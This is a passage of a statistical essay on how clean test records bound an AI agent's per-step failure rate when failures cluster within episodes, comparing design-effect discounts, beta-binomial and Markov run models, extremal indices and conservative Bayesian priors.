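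How much stronger the evidence from the long episodes is depends on when failures begin. If the hazard is the same at every step, a chance of failure of at most 1.49% over 500 steps means a chance of at most 0.015% over the first five, which is one hundredth of the other developer's bound. If the agent either understands the task at the first step or never does, the extra 495 steps provide no evidence. The bound on p also depends on how many steps fail in a failing episode. If only one does, the bound is 0.003% for the long episodes and 0.3% for the short ones. If every step fails, it is 1.49% for both.

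Strigini and Littlewood suggest choosing a unit in which the failure rate is roughly constant. If a procedure's running time has no connection with whether it fails, testers should count runs. If risk builds up with use, time is the better measure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that flight-control systems are most likely to have a safety-related failure at take-off and landing. They therefore suggest a rate per flight instead of the more natural rate per hour. A ten-hour flight has one take-off and one landing, just like a one-hour flight.

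With a fixed budget of steps, longer episodes also mean fewer trials. If the developer in the running example spent the 10,000 steps on twenty episodes of 500, the bound on q would be 13.9%. Strigini and Littlewood warn that when some missions are much riskier than others for unknown reasons, a few long test runs may all happen to come from the safer kind.

Episodes in a real test usually differ in length, often because the agent decides when it has finished. The bound on q needs no correction for this if the tester draws tasks at random from the mix that users will bring, because q is the share of all episodes, long or short, that contain a failure.

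But the overall failure rate can be low even when the rate among long episodes is high. Suppose that 190 of the 200 test episodes have five steps and ten have 500. The long episodes contain 84% of the steps, but they count as only ten trials, so the bound on their failure probability is 25.9%. Counting steps instead would only lower the bound for a 500-step episode to 22.3%, even if all 5,950 steps were independent and equally risky.

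Unequal episode lengths also make the per-step rate ambiguous. One way to define it is to average the share of failed steps across episodes, which gives every episode equal weight. That average can't exceed q, so its bound is 1.49% whatever the lengths. It is a poor measure for an agent that stops at its first failure, because an episode that fails at step 1 has a share of 100%.

The other version divides the expected number of failed steps by the expected number of steps, which gives every step equal weight. The formula p = qc/L still holds if L is the mean length, but c can now be larger than L because the failing episodes may be longer than average. Suppose half of all episodes have 5 steps and half have 95, so the mean is 50. If only long episodes fail, and they fail at every step, then c is 95 and the bound on p is 1.49% × 95/50, or 2.8%, almost twice the bound on q. This is a realistic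 concern for any agent that keeps trying when stuck, because its failing episodes will tend to be longer than the rest.

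## Discounting steps for their correlation

The formula p = qc/L requires the mean number of failed steps in a failing episode, which a clean test can't provide. Survey statisticians describe clustering with a correlation instead. People in one village share a school, a climate and a job market, so fifty interviews there give less information about the country than one interview in each of fifty villages. Statisticians usually measure how alike the members of a group are and reduce the effective sample size to match. Testers can discount an agent's steps in the same way.

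### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two steps picked at random from the same episode, with a failed step scored as 1 and a clean one as 0. If both steps fail with probability P₂, then

ρ = (P₂ − p²) / [p(1 − p)].

p² is the probability that two independent steps both fail. The table below describes an agent that fails at 10% of its steps, with one pair of steps from each of 1,000 episodes.

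| ρ | Both fail | One fails | Neither fails | Chance that one fails if the other did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 162 | 819 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 855 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100% |

Every row contains 200 failures in 2,000 steps. Only their arrangement differs.

The last column equals p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost exactly ρ when failures are rare. A correlation that looks small can therefore describe strong clustering. If ρ = 0.1 and one step of an episode has failed, any other step of that episode has about a 10% chance of having failed too. For an agent with a per-step failure rate of 0.03%, that is more than 300 times the usual rate.

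*Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines this correlation, ρ, as a share of variance, so ρ = 0.1 means a tenth of the variation in step outcomes comes from differences between episodes and the rest from variation within them.

### The design effect

Let K be the number of failed steps in an episode. K is the sum of L outcomes, each with variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. An episode has L(L − 1) ordered pairs of steps, and their average covariance is ρp(1 − p). Therefore

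Var(K) = Lp(1 − p) + L(L − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Lp(1 − p) × [1 + (L − 1)ρ].

If the steps were independent, the variance would be Lp(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It also applies to the failure rate estimated from the whole test, because averaging over N independent episodes shrinks both variances equally. The effective sample size is the number of steps divided by the design effect:

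NL / [1 + (L − 1)ρ].

According to the UN Statistics Division, Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the variance of an estimate from a complex survey divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. Lynn and Gabler cite the same work for the formula for clusters. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) uses a statistical model to derive a more general version that also covers unequal weights. Medical researchers use the formula to plan cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits Donner, Birkett and Buck with the simple version for such trials.

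Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials gives a "discounted" bound on p. The results for the running example are below.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective steps | Discounted 95% bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 6,711 | 0.045% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1,695 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 392 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 1.49% |

The two ends of the table match the bounds from counting steps and counting episodes. In between, even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number of steps by a third. The loss grows with cluster size. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 raises standard errors by 4% in clusters of 10 and more than triples them in clusters of 1,000.

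The design effect depends on what the tester is estimating, as the UN Statistics Division points out for surveys, so an agent can have more than one. Formatting errors may cluster heavily if they all come from one misread instruction, while timeouts from a slow server may be scattered. A tester who wants separate bounds for the two kinds of failure needs a separate ρ for each.

Variation in episode length also raises the design effect. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives an approximation based on the average cluster size and how much the sizes vary. If half the episodes have 5 steps and half have 95, the average is still 50, but at ρ = 0.1 the design effect rises from 5.9 to 9.95, and the effective sample falls from 1,695 steps to 1,005. This happens because most of the steps are now in the long episodes, where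 each step is correlated with more others.

### A ceiling on what longer episodes add

At a fixed ρ above zero, making episodes longer can't raise the effective sample size above N/ρ, where N is the number of episodes. With 200 episodes and ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 2,000 steps, and fifty-step episodes give an effective sample of 1,695. Making those episodes ten times as long would add 90,000 steps to the test but only 270 to the effective sample. Doubling the number of fifty-step episodes would add 10,000 steps to the test and 1,695 to the effective sample. Each episode counts for at most 1/ρ independent trials, so a long episode counts as just one trial only when ρ = 1.

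Hemming and colleagues describe a medical trial that ran into this limit. Researchers in the English West Midlands wanted to test whether support workers could raise the share of mothers breastfeeding at six weeks from 40% to 50%. They had to assign whole teams of midwives, and the region had only 40 teams, or 20 per arm. Assigning mothers individually would have required 385 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning teams can give the same chance only if each arm has more than 385ρ teams. Earlier trials suggested a ρ between 0.005 and 0.07. At the lower value, 385ρ is about 2, and 22 mothers per team would be enough. At the upper value, it is about 27, so 20 teams per arm would be too few, however many mothers each team had. The smallest rise they could then detect was about 12 percentage points, which would take 189 mothers per team.

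The same check works for an agent. To get a discounted bound of 0.03%, the developer needs an effective sample of 10,000 steps. At ρ = 0.1, that requires more than 1,000 episodes, however long each one is.

### Does the discount fit a clean record?

In *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) interpret the effective sample size as the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally wide confidence interval when samples are large. It is calculated from a variance, which describes how much the estimated failure rate would vary from one test to the next. The rule of three depends instead on the probability that no step fails. Two agents can have the same p and the same ρ but different chances of a clean record, so it isn't obvious that 1,695 can replace n in that rule.

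One way to check is to choose a model of the clustering and calculate the chance of a clean record directly. In the beta-binomial model, each episode has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution on the range from 0 to 1, and its steps fail independently at that rate. Franco and colleagues used this model to generate artificial populations for their simulations. The beta distribution's two parameters are mp and m(1 − p), where m = (1 − ρ)/ρ. For ρ = 0.1, m is 9.

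The hazard has a simple form in this model. After i clean steps it is

mp / (m + i).

It equals p at the first step and then falls, because each clean step makes it more likely that the episode drew a low failure rate. At ρ = 0.1 it has halved by the tenth step, and by the fiftieth it is 16% of p. Over fifty steps the hazards sum to

9p × (1/9 + 1/10 + … + 1/58) = 17.4p,

and over 200 episodes to about 3,471p. A clean record has a probability of 5% when this total is about 3, which gives an upper bound on p of 0.086%.

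The discounted bound at the same correlation was 0.18%, about twice as high. Under the beta-binomial model, the clean record is equivalent to 3,471 independent steps, compared with 1,695 under discounting. The beta-binomial bound is also lower at other correlations, with 0.037% against 0.045% at ρ = 0.01 and 0.33% against 0.76% at ρ = 0.5. The two methods agree only at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1.

The evidence from a test without failures also has no ceiling at N/ρ, which limits only how precisely a test can estimate a failure rate. With 200 episodes of 500 steps and ρ = 0.1, the hazards sum to 7,363p, far more than the supposed maximum of 2,000p. The total keeps growing as episodes get longer, though only about as fast as the logarithm of their length.

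### Why the discount is too large

A similar discrepancy arises with class sizes. A school with one class of 10 pupils and one of 90 has an average class size of 50, but the average over pupils is 82 because most pupils are in the large class.

Failed steps are like the pupils and failing episodes like the classes. The mean number of failures per failing episode, c, is the average class size. The design effect is close to the average that a pupil would report. If a tester picks one failed step at random, the other L − 1 steps of its episode have each failed with probability of about ρ. The episode therefore contains about 1 + (L − 1)ρ failures, which is the design effect. An episode with K failures is K times as likely to supply the chosen step as an episode with one, so the exact average over failed steps is

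E[K²] / E[K],

where E means the average over all episodes.

This ratio is never below c. Clean episodes have K = 0, so leaving them out multiplies both averages by the same factor and doesn't change the ratio. Among failing episodes, the mean of K is c and the mean of K² is c² + v, where v is the variance of K. The ratio is therefore c + v/c, which equals c only when every failing episode has the same number of failures.

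In the beta-binomial example, 44% of failing episodes contain a single failed step, while a few contain many. Failing episodes average 2.9 failed steps, and the design effect is 5.9. Episodes with many failures contribute heavily to the variance, but an episode with thirty failures matters no more to a clean record than an episode with one, since the record is clean only if neither occurs.

The gap can be much wider. For the earlier agent that fails once in each of eleven out of twelve bad episodes and at all fifty steps in the twelfth, the correct bound on p is 0.15%. On average, a failed step belongs to an episode with 41 failures, so the discounted bound is 1.2%, eight times too high. For its counterpart with exactly five failures in every bad episode, the discount gives the correct bound.

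The error is at least on the safe side. If ρ is right and failures are rare, the discounted bound is at worst slightly too low. In the running example, the inequality limits the shortfall to 1.5% of the bound's value. But this caution requires more testing. If the beta-binomial model is right and ρ is 0.1, a developer who relies on the discounted bound needs about 410 clean episodes to show what 200 already support.

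### Failures that come in runs

The beta-binomial model does not account for the order of steps. If an episode's first two steps have failed, its third step and its fiftieth are equally likely to fail. For many agents, it may be more realistic to assume that a failure makes the next step more likely to fail and that this effect fades over later steps.

In *A binary Markov process model for random testing*, Chen and Mills (1996) proposed a model of this kind for software. It replaces the usual assumption that test runs are independent, which they considered easy to violate. They showed that correlation between runs can't in general be ignored when estimating reliability. Besides the corrupted memory and slowly changing inputs described earlier, Salako and Zhao mention another cause of correlation, surroundings that become steadily more stressful, which Strigini described in a 1996 paper.

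Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a two-state model that Klotz published in 1973 and that is consistent with Chen and Mills's. They apply it to successive demands on a safety system, but it can equally describe the steps of an episode. A failed step is followed by another failed step with probability λ, so in a long episode a run of failures lasts 1/(1 − λ) steps on average. For the overall failure rate to stay at p, runs must begin as often as they end. The probability of a failure after a clean step is therefore (1 − λ)p/(1 − p), and an episode of L steps is clean with probability

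(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(L − 1).

If λ = p, the steps are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)^L. If λ = 1, the first step determines the outcome of the whole episode and the probability is 1 − p. For λ between p and 1, each step after the first adds a hazard of about (1 − λ)p.

When failures are rare, the correlation between neighbouring steps is close to λ, and between steps d apart it is about λ^d, which soon becomes negligible as d grows. A λ of 73% therefore gives an average correlation ρ of only 0.1 over all pairs of steps in a fifty-step episode. At that ρ, this model can be compared directly with the beta-binomial one, and its bound on p is 0.10%, again well below the discounted 0.18%.

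The next table gives the bounds for four agents that all have ρ = 0.1, so they have the same design effect and the same discounted bound of 0.18%.

| How the failures cluster | Failures per failing episode (c) | 95% bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly six in every failing episode | 6 | 0.18% |
| In runs, with λ = 73% | 3.5 | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial | 2.9 | 0.086% |
| One in most failing episodes, fifty in one out of 450 | 1.1 | 0.033% |

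The bounds differ by a factor of more than five. A tester can't determine which of them applies from ρ alone, even if it is known exactly, but can from c, because p = qc/L requires no other information about the clustering.

For long episodes in the run model, c approaches 1/(1 − λ) while the design effect approaches (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). The discount is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + λ, which is always less than two.

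Measuring the wrong correlation can cause a much bigger error. The formula needs the average correlation over all pairs of steps in an episode, including those far apart. If a developer instead measures the correlation between adjacent steps, finds 0.73 and uses that as ρ, the design effect comes out at about 37 instead of 5.9, and the bound at 1.1% instead of 0.18%. Because the average includes distant pairs, a ρ measured on short episodes may not suit long ones. In the run model, the average correlation falls from 0.1 to about 0.01 when episodes grow from 50 steps to 500, so the ceiling of N/ρ rises roughly in proportion to their length.

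Extreme-value theory, the part of statistics that deals with rare large values such as floods, has a discount better suited to clean records. This discount is the extremal index, θ, the reciprocal of the mean number of extreme observations in a cluster. In a long series of n observations, each extreme with a small probability p, the chance that none is extreme is about (1 − p)^(nθ). If a river is in flood on 1% of days and a flood lasts five days on average, θ is 0.2. The chance of 100 days without a flood is then 0.99^20, or 82%. Treating the days as independent would give 0.99^100, or 37%.

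The exponent nθ is an effective sample size for the event that no failures occur. In a test of an agent, the clusters are the failing episodes, so θ is 1/c and the effective number of steps is NL/c, which is the same result as counting episodes gives. In a long series from the run model, θ is 1 − λ. The extremal index depends only on the average cluster size, whereas the design effect also depends on how much the sizes vary.

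### Survey intervals for rare cases

Survey statisticians often estimate proportions close to zero from clustered samples. Their standard interval is the estimate plus or minus a margin of error. The American Community Survey, the largest US household survey, publishes such intervals. This method works badly for rare characteristics. If a sample has no positive cases, the estimated margin of error is zero, so the interval contains only zero.

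*Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) proposes a modified exact binomial interval. The statistician estimates the design effect from the survey, divides both the sample size and the number of positive cases by it, and puts the results into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The adjusted number of positive cases need not be a whole number. Graubard and Korn applied the method to HIV infection and cocaine use in American health surveys. In limited simulations, their intervals contained the true proportion more reliably than three alternatives.

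They reduced the effective sample size a little further when there were few clusters. In a test of 10,000 steps, this takes off about 1% with 200 episodes and about 12% with 20.

With very few failures, the estimated design effect depends on very few episodes. If only one of the 200 episodes fails, the estimate roughly equals the number of failed steps in that episode, so it is 1 for one failed step, 5 for five and about 50 for all fifty. With five failed steps, the one-sided 95% limit on p is about 0.24%. Counting episodes gives the same answer, because one failure in 200 episodes gives a limit of 2.35% on q, and multiplying by 5/50 gives 0.235%. Both calculations rely on the one failing episode being typical of all failing episodes.

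To measure how much such uncertainty matters, Franco and colleagues simulated 648 combinations of cluster size, correlation, sample size and other survey features, drawing 10,000 samples for each. With clustered data and a simple estimate of the design effect, the intervals tended to contain the true proportion less often than the intended 95%, and the shortfall was worst when few positive cases were expected. With the true design effect, serious problems were rare for all but the standard margin-of-error interval. They concluded that the main difficulty is estimating the effective sample size. Assuming a single correlation for the whole population improved the estimates, even though that assumption was unrealistically simple.

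This is encouraging for a tester who has a reliable value of ρ from elsewhere. But the simulated clusters had at most seven members and the expected proportions were 5% or more, which is far from a fifty-step episode with a failure rate below 0.1%. Franco and colleagues also excluded every sample whose estimated variance was zero, including all samples without a positive case. The simulations therefore provide no evidence about intervals for a clean record.

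The design effect is undefined for a clean record because it is the ratio of the estimated variance to the variance for a simple random sample, and both are zero. The R function *svyciprop* offers seven kinds of interval for proportions in surveys. According to its documentation, all of them contain the true value too rarely when it is close enough to zero, and none works when the observed proportion is exactly zero. At least one implementation of the Korn–Graubard interval avoids the problem by setting the effective sample size equal to the actual one when there are no positive cases. For an agent, that would cancel the discount and treat all 10,000 steps as independent, even though a clean record contains no information about clustering.

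A tester with a clean record has no failures from which to estimate how failures cluster. Statisticians in New Zealand faced a milder form of this problem in a 1999 survey of gambling. They estimated that 1.3% of people were problem gamblers and 0.5% pathological gamblers, as *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* reports. They wanted to use Graubard and Korn's method but worried that their survey, with its small clusters and very unequal weights, was too different from those in the original simulations. They had no earlier data on these gamblers, so they had to estimate the clustering from the few cases in their own sample.

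## Bounds when the correlation is unknown

Two agents can each fail in 1.5% of episodes but have very different per-step failure rates. Suppose one fails at a single step of a bad episode and then recovers, while the other fails at all fifty steps. Each has a 0.985^200, or 4.9%, chance of completing 200 episodes without a failure, so a clean record is equally likely from either. But the second agent's per-step failure rate is 1.5%, fifty times the first's 0.03%.

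An assessor cannot tell these agents apart by analyzing the clean record. If episodes are independent, the probability of the record is (1 − q)^N, which depends on neither ρ nor c, the mean number of failed steps in a failing episode. An assessor who thought the two agents equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards, however long the test. Without outside evidence, the assessor has to assume the worst case, c = L.

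Like the design effect, the usual estimator of ρ is undefined for a clean record. With B as the mean square between episodes and W as the mean square within them, it is

(B − W) / [B + (L − 1)W].

When every step is clean, B and W are both zero and the result is 0/0.

A clean record constrains p and ρ jointly. Suppose someone already knows that an agent fails at 0.1% of its steps. If the steps were independent, 10,000 of them would all be clean in about one of every 22,000 tests. If all the steps in each episode succeeded or failed together, all 10,000 would be clean in 82% of tests. After seeing a clean record, that person should conclude that the failures cluster strongly. For someone who doesn't know p, the same record fits either a low failure rate or a higher one with strong clustering.

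### Evidence from other failures

An earlier or weaker model fails more often, so its failures can provide outside evidence about clustering. That evidence may not apply to the model being tested, because the changes that make a model better can also change how its failures cluster.

Suppose an earlier model misread its instructions in 1% of episodes and then failed at every step. In all other episodes it made careless slips at 10% of steps, independently of one another. Its ρ is 0.08 and its c is 5.5. The new model no longer makes slips but still misreads its instructions in 1% of episodes. Its per-step failure rate has fallen from 11% to 1%, while ρ has risen to 1 and c to 50. The new model has a 13% chance of passing 200 episodes cleanly. If it does, a developer who uses the earlier model's c will report an upper bound of 0.16%, although the true failure rate is 1%. If training had instead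 removed the misreadings and left the slips, ρ would have dropped to zero.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe two sources of error in any forecast based on earlier products. The sample may be too small, and the new product may not belong to the same population. They know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products that would settle whether it belongs. Even if it does, a short history of success supports only modest confidence. After n successes in n independent attempts, and with no prior knowledge, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten earlier models all had a c below 5, the next model would still have a one in twelve chance of having a c of 5 or more.

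Less severe failures, such as badly formatted commands, may be common even in a test with no serious ones. Collecting them takes no extra work, and they come from the agent and tasks being tested. But their causes may differ from those of serious failures. A badly formatted command usually produces an error message, which helps the agent correct itself at the next step. A false belief about what the user wants produces no such message, so serious failures could continue for many more consecutive steps than minor ones.

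A tester can also induce failures, for example by inserting a wrong step into an episode, and then count how many later steps fail. This measures how long a run of failures lasts without waiting for a rare one to begin. But the tester chooses the type and position of the mistake. A mistake planted at step 25 can spoil at most 26 of the fifty steps, while a misreading at the start can spoil all of them. The agent may also notice a planted mistake more easily than one of its own.

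Testers can also produce failures by giving the agent unusually hard inputs. Salako and Zhao warn that if testers scatter hard cases among easy ones, failures may alternate with successes, creating a negative correlation that is absent in ordinary use. Mechanical engineers can often learn how a part behaves under normal loads by testing it under extreme ones. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, where "stress" has no clear definition and failures come from particular combinations of events.

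The last source is expert judgement. Someone who knows whether the agent rereads its history, and whether anything checks its work, may be able to say how long a mistake is likely to last. The number of failed steps in a bad episode is probably easier to estimate than a correlation coefficient. Littlewood and Strigini consider it hard to turn such opinions into a probability distribution. They add that software engineers have often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence.

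Engineers had the same difficulty when they tried to make systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The gain depends on how often the versions fail together. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found a smaller gain than independent failures would give, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Measuring this dependence directly would take as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. Even if dependence was low in earlier projects, engineers can't be nearly certain that it will be low in the next one.

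### Reporting a range

If outside evidence gives only a range for ρ, the developer can report the bound at both ends of that range. In the running example, the discounted bound on p is 0.06% at ρ = 0.02 and 0.32% at ρ = 0.2. The discounted bound suits this purpose because it is at worst slightly too low.

It may be more useful to start with a target for p and calculate how much clustering there can be before the test no longer supports it. Since p = qc/L, the test supports the target as long as c is at most the target times L, divided by the bound on q. The next table gives this limit for fifty-step episodes.

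| Target for p | 200 clean episodes | 1,000 clean episodes | 5,000 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | c up to 10 | any c | any c |
| 0.1% | c up to 3.4 | c up to 16.7 | any c |
| 0.03% | c up to 1.01 | c up to 5.0 | c up to 25 |

With 200 episodes, the claim that p is below 0.1% holds only if failing episodes average at most 3.4 failed steps. Any ρ up to about 0.047 guarantees this. Readers who disagree about clustering can check the claim against their own assumptions.

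The outside estimate has its own margin of error, which the final bound should include. Suppose failures of an earlier version give a 97.5% upper limit of 5 on c, and the new agent's failures cluster in the same way. The developer can combine this limit with a 97.5% upper bound on q, which is 1.83% for 200 clean episodes. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. The combined 95% bound on p is 1.83% × 5/50, or 0.18%. Treating 5 as the exact value of c would give 0.15%.

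### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian assessor can put uncertainty about q and c into the calculation directly. The simplest prior for q is uniform, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the record, (1 − q)^n, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. After n clean episodes, the probability that q is greater than b is

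(1 − b)^(n + 1).

This is the ordinary formula with one extra clean trial, so for 200 episodes the 95% bound is 1.48% instead of 1.49%. Anyone who holds the uniform prior should be 95% sure that q is below 1.48%, whereas a confidence limit is not a probability statement about q.

Few developers would hold that prior, since it gives even odds that the agent fails in more than half of its tasks. Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives a bound of 0.95% for the same record. Winkler and colleagues point out that such priors can lead to conflicting advice when there are no failures, and they recommend using real prior information. Kerman notes that the prior's influence is most conspicuous in this case. After one clean trial, a beta prior with both parameters equal to 0.001, which is among those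 statisticians call noninformative, gives a 98.6% probability that the failure rate is below one in a million.

Beliefs about c matter even more, because the test can't correct them. Suppose an assessor has a uniform prior for q and thinks, independently of q, that c is either 1 or 50. The clean test leaves the probabilities of these two values unchanged. If the assessor is certain that c is 1, the 95% bound on p is 0.03%. A 4% probability that c is 50 raises the bound only to 0.042%, but a 10% probability raises it to 0.34%, because the probability that c is 50 then exceeds the 5% chance of error that the bound allows.

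### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Most assessors can't justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a few beliefs. It gives the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that q is at most 0.1%, has no other beliefs about it, and wants to know whether q is below 1%. The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 0.1%, since of all the rates that meet the goal, this one is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 25% just above 1%, since of all the rates that break the bound, the lowest is most likely to produce one. After 200 clean episodes, the confidence that q is below 1% is at least

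0.75 × 0.999^200 / (0.75 × 0.999^200 + 0.25 × 0.99^200) = 94.8%.

With an initial confidence of 50% instead of 75%, the result would be 85.9%.

Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt that tests are independent. They used their two-state model, in which λ is the probability that one failure is followed by another. The assessor states a full prior for the failure probability per test, and the probabilities that successive outcomes are negatively correlated and positively correlated. The assessor must also be fairly confident already that the target is met, but not so confident that testing would be pointless.

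The theorem gives the lowest possible confidence in a bound b as 1/(1 + Q). Q is the probability of a clean record from a system that breaks the bound, divided by the probability of a clean record from one that meets it. The worst prior makes Q as large as possible. It puts all the belief in positive correlation at λ = 1 for failure rates above b, because all tests then succeed or fail together and a bad system can easily pass. It puts all the belief in negative correlation at λ = 0 for rates below b, because a good system is least likely to pass there. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the theorem gives the same answer as ordinary Bayesian inference.

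Salako and Zhao applied this to a target of one failure per 10,000 demands, which assessors had set for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. They imagined three assessors who all expected a failure rate of one in 10,000 but were 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system met the target. Each assessor gave a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative. All three assessors' confidence rose with the number of clean tests and then fell. The theorem gives these values for the assessor who starts at 63%.

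| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Lowest confidence with doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Salako and Zhao proved that if we give even a small probability to positive correlation between test outcomes, confidence that the system meets its target eventually falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. If all tests share one outcome, a system that fails at a rate just above the target passes any number of them with probability 99.99%. If failures are independent, even a system that very rarely fails becomes less likely to pass every test as the number of tests grows. After enough clean tests, shared outcomes therefore explain the record better than independent failures do. Allowing for possible negative correlation has almost no effect on confidence.

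In the companion paper, Salako and Zhao replaced the full prior with a single belief about how likely the system is to meet an engineering goal. For a goal of one failure per 100,000 tests, and after 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% bound was 0.0047% if the results were independent. Assigning a 0.35% probability to positive correlation between results raised the bound to 10%, more than 2,000 times as high.

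Confidence does not collapse in this way if the assessor thinks the system might be perfect, because a perfect system also passes every test. Someone who is 70% sure the system is perfect and assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation ends up about 93% confident, however long the test. Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for simple reactor protection software but not for driverless cars, which rely on machine learning. AI agents also rely on machine learning, so they are much more like the cars.

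A few failures can also help, because a test with both failures and successes can't have come from a system whose outcomes are always the same. This rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty if the assessor's initial beliefs are strong enough and a long enough run of clean tests follows.

### Why fresh starts matter

Salako and Zhao's model treats all the tests as one chain, so at λ = 1 they all share a single outcome. For an agent, that describes a test of one very long episode. If the agent is instead tested on N independent episodes, perfect correlation within each episode still leaves N separate trials. An agent with a per-step failure rate just above b then passes the test with probability (1 − b)^N, which falls as N grows.

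The method needs only a small change to allow for this. Let g be the assessor's confidence that p is at most some low rate r, and let d be the probability that the steps of an episode are positively correlated, where d is no more than 1 − g. Setting negative correlation aside, the lowest confidence that p is below b is A/(A + D), where

A = g(1 − r)^(NL) and D = (1 − g − d)(1 − b)^(NL) + d(1 − b)^N.

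A is the contribution of an agent that meets the goal. The first term of D comes from a bad agent with independent steps, and the second from a bad agent whose steps fail together. The running example here uses g = 75% and r = 0.001%.

| Belief that steps are positively correlated (d) | 95% bound on p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019% |
| 1% | 0.022% |
| 5% | 0.17% |
| 10% | 0.51% |
| 25% | 0.97% |

A small doubt about clustering raises the bound only a little, but at 5% doubt the bound is already nine times as high as with none. Even in the last row, where the assessor expects any agent that misses the goal to fail at all fifty steps, the bound does not rise as drastically as it did for the reactor.

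Longer episodes and more episodes now have opposite effects. With d = 5%, making the 200 clean episodes ten times as long would raise the bound from 0.17% to 0.62%, while having ten times as many clean episodes would lower it to 0.06%. Either change brings the test to 100,000 clean steps. An agent that fails independently at 0.001% of steps has a 37% chance of completing that many without a failure, which weakens the case for a good agent. Adding episodes also makes a bad agent much less likely to produce a clean record, but lengthening them does not.

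The increase for longer episodes depends on the worst prior, which puts every good agent's failure rate exactly at the goal. If the assessor could justify 75% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in ten million, the bound would be about 0.12% for either length.

### Very low failure rates

The calculations so far show how much the final confidence depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini made this point about all safety-critical software. Regulators at the time wanted some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

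They assumed a constant failure rate and a flat prior over its possible values. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further period t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so however long a system has run without failing, it has only an even chance of running as long again. An assessor with no other evidence would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to give even odds that the system will survive another billion. The uniform prior on q gives nearly the same result for an agent. After 200 clean episodes, the chance that the next 200 are also clean is 201/401, or 50.1%.

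A stronger prior doesn't solve this problem, because the assessor must be almost as confident before the test as after it. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone must believe in advance to give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a clean test of 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the assessor puts that chance at 45.8% before the test, and the test raises it to 50%. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion start even closer to 50%.

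Even if the failure rate is constant and failures don't cluster, a short clean test provides too little evidence to support a claim that the failure rate is very low, and better statistical methods can't add more. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining the test with evidence about the design and the developer's record would help, but not enough when the claimed rate is several orders of magnitude lower than the test alone can support.

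Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts became whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. A developer who can run an agent through a million episodes faces the same doubts.

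### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

A worst-case prior puts all its probability on a few exact failure rates and none on the rates in between. This is an odd set of beliefs, because nobody thinks that an agent's failure rate must be either exactly 0.001% or just above the bound under test.

The caution also requires much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many clean tests would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. A uniform prior requires 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those three probabilities requires 46,861 tests, about ten times as many. An assessor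 who uses the uniform prior therefore avoids nine tenths of the testing by relying on its exact shape within the three ranges, which is probably the hardest part to justify.

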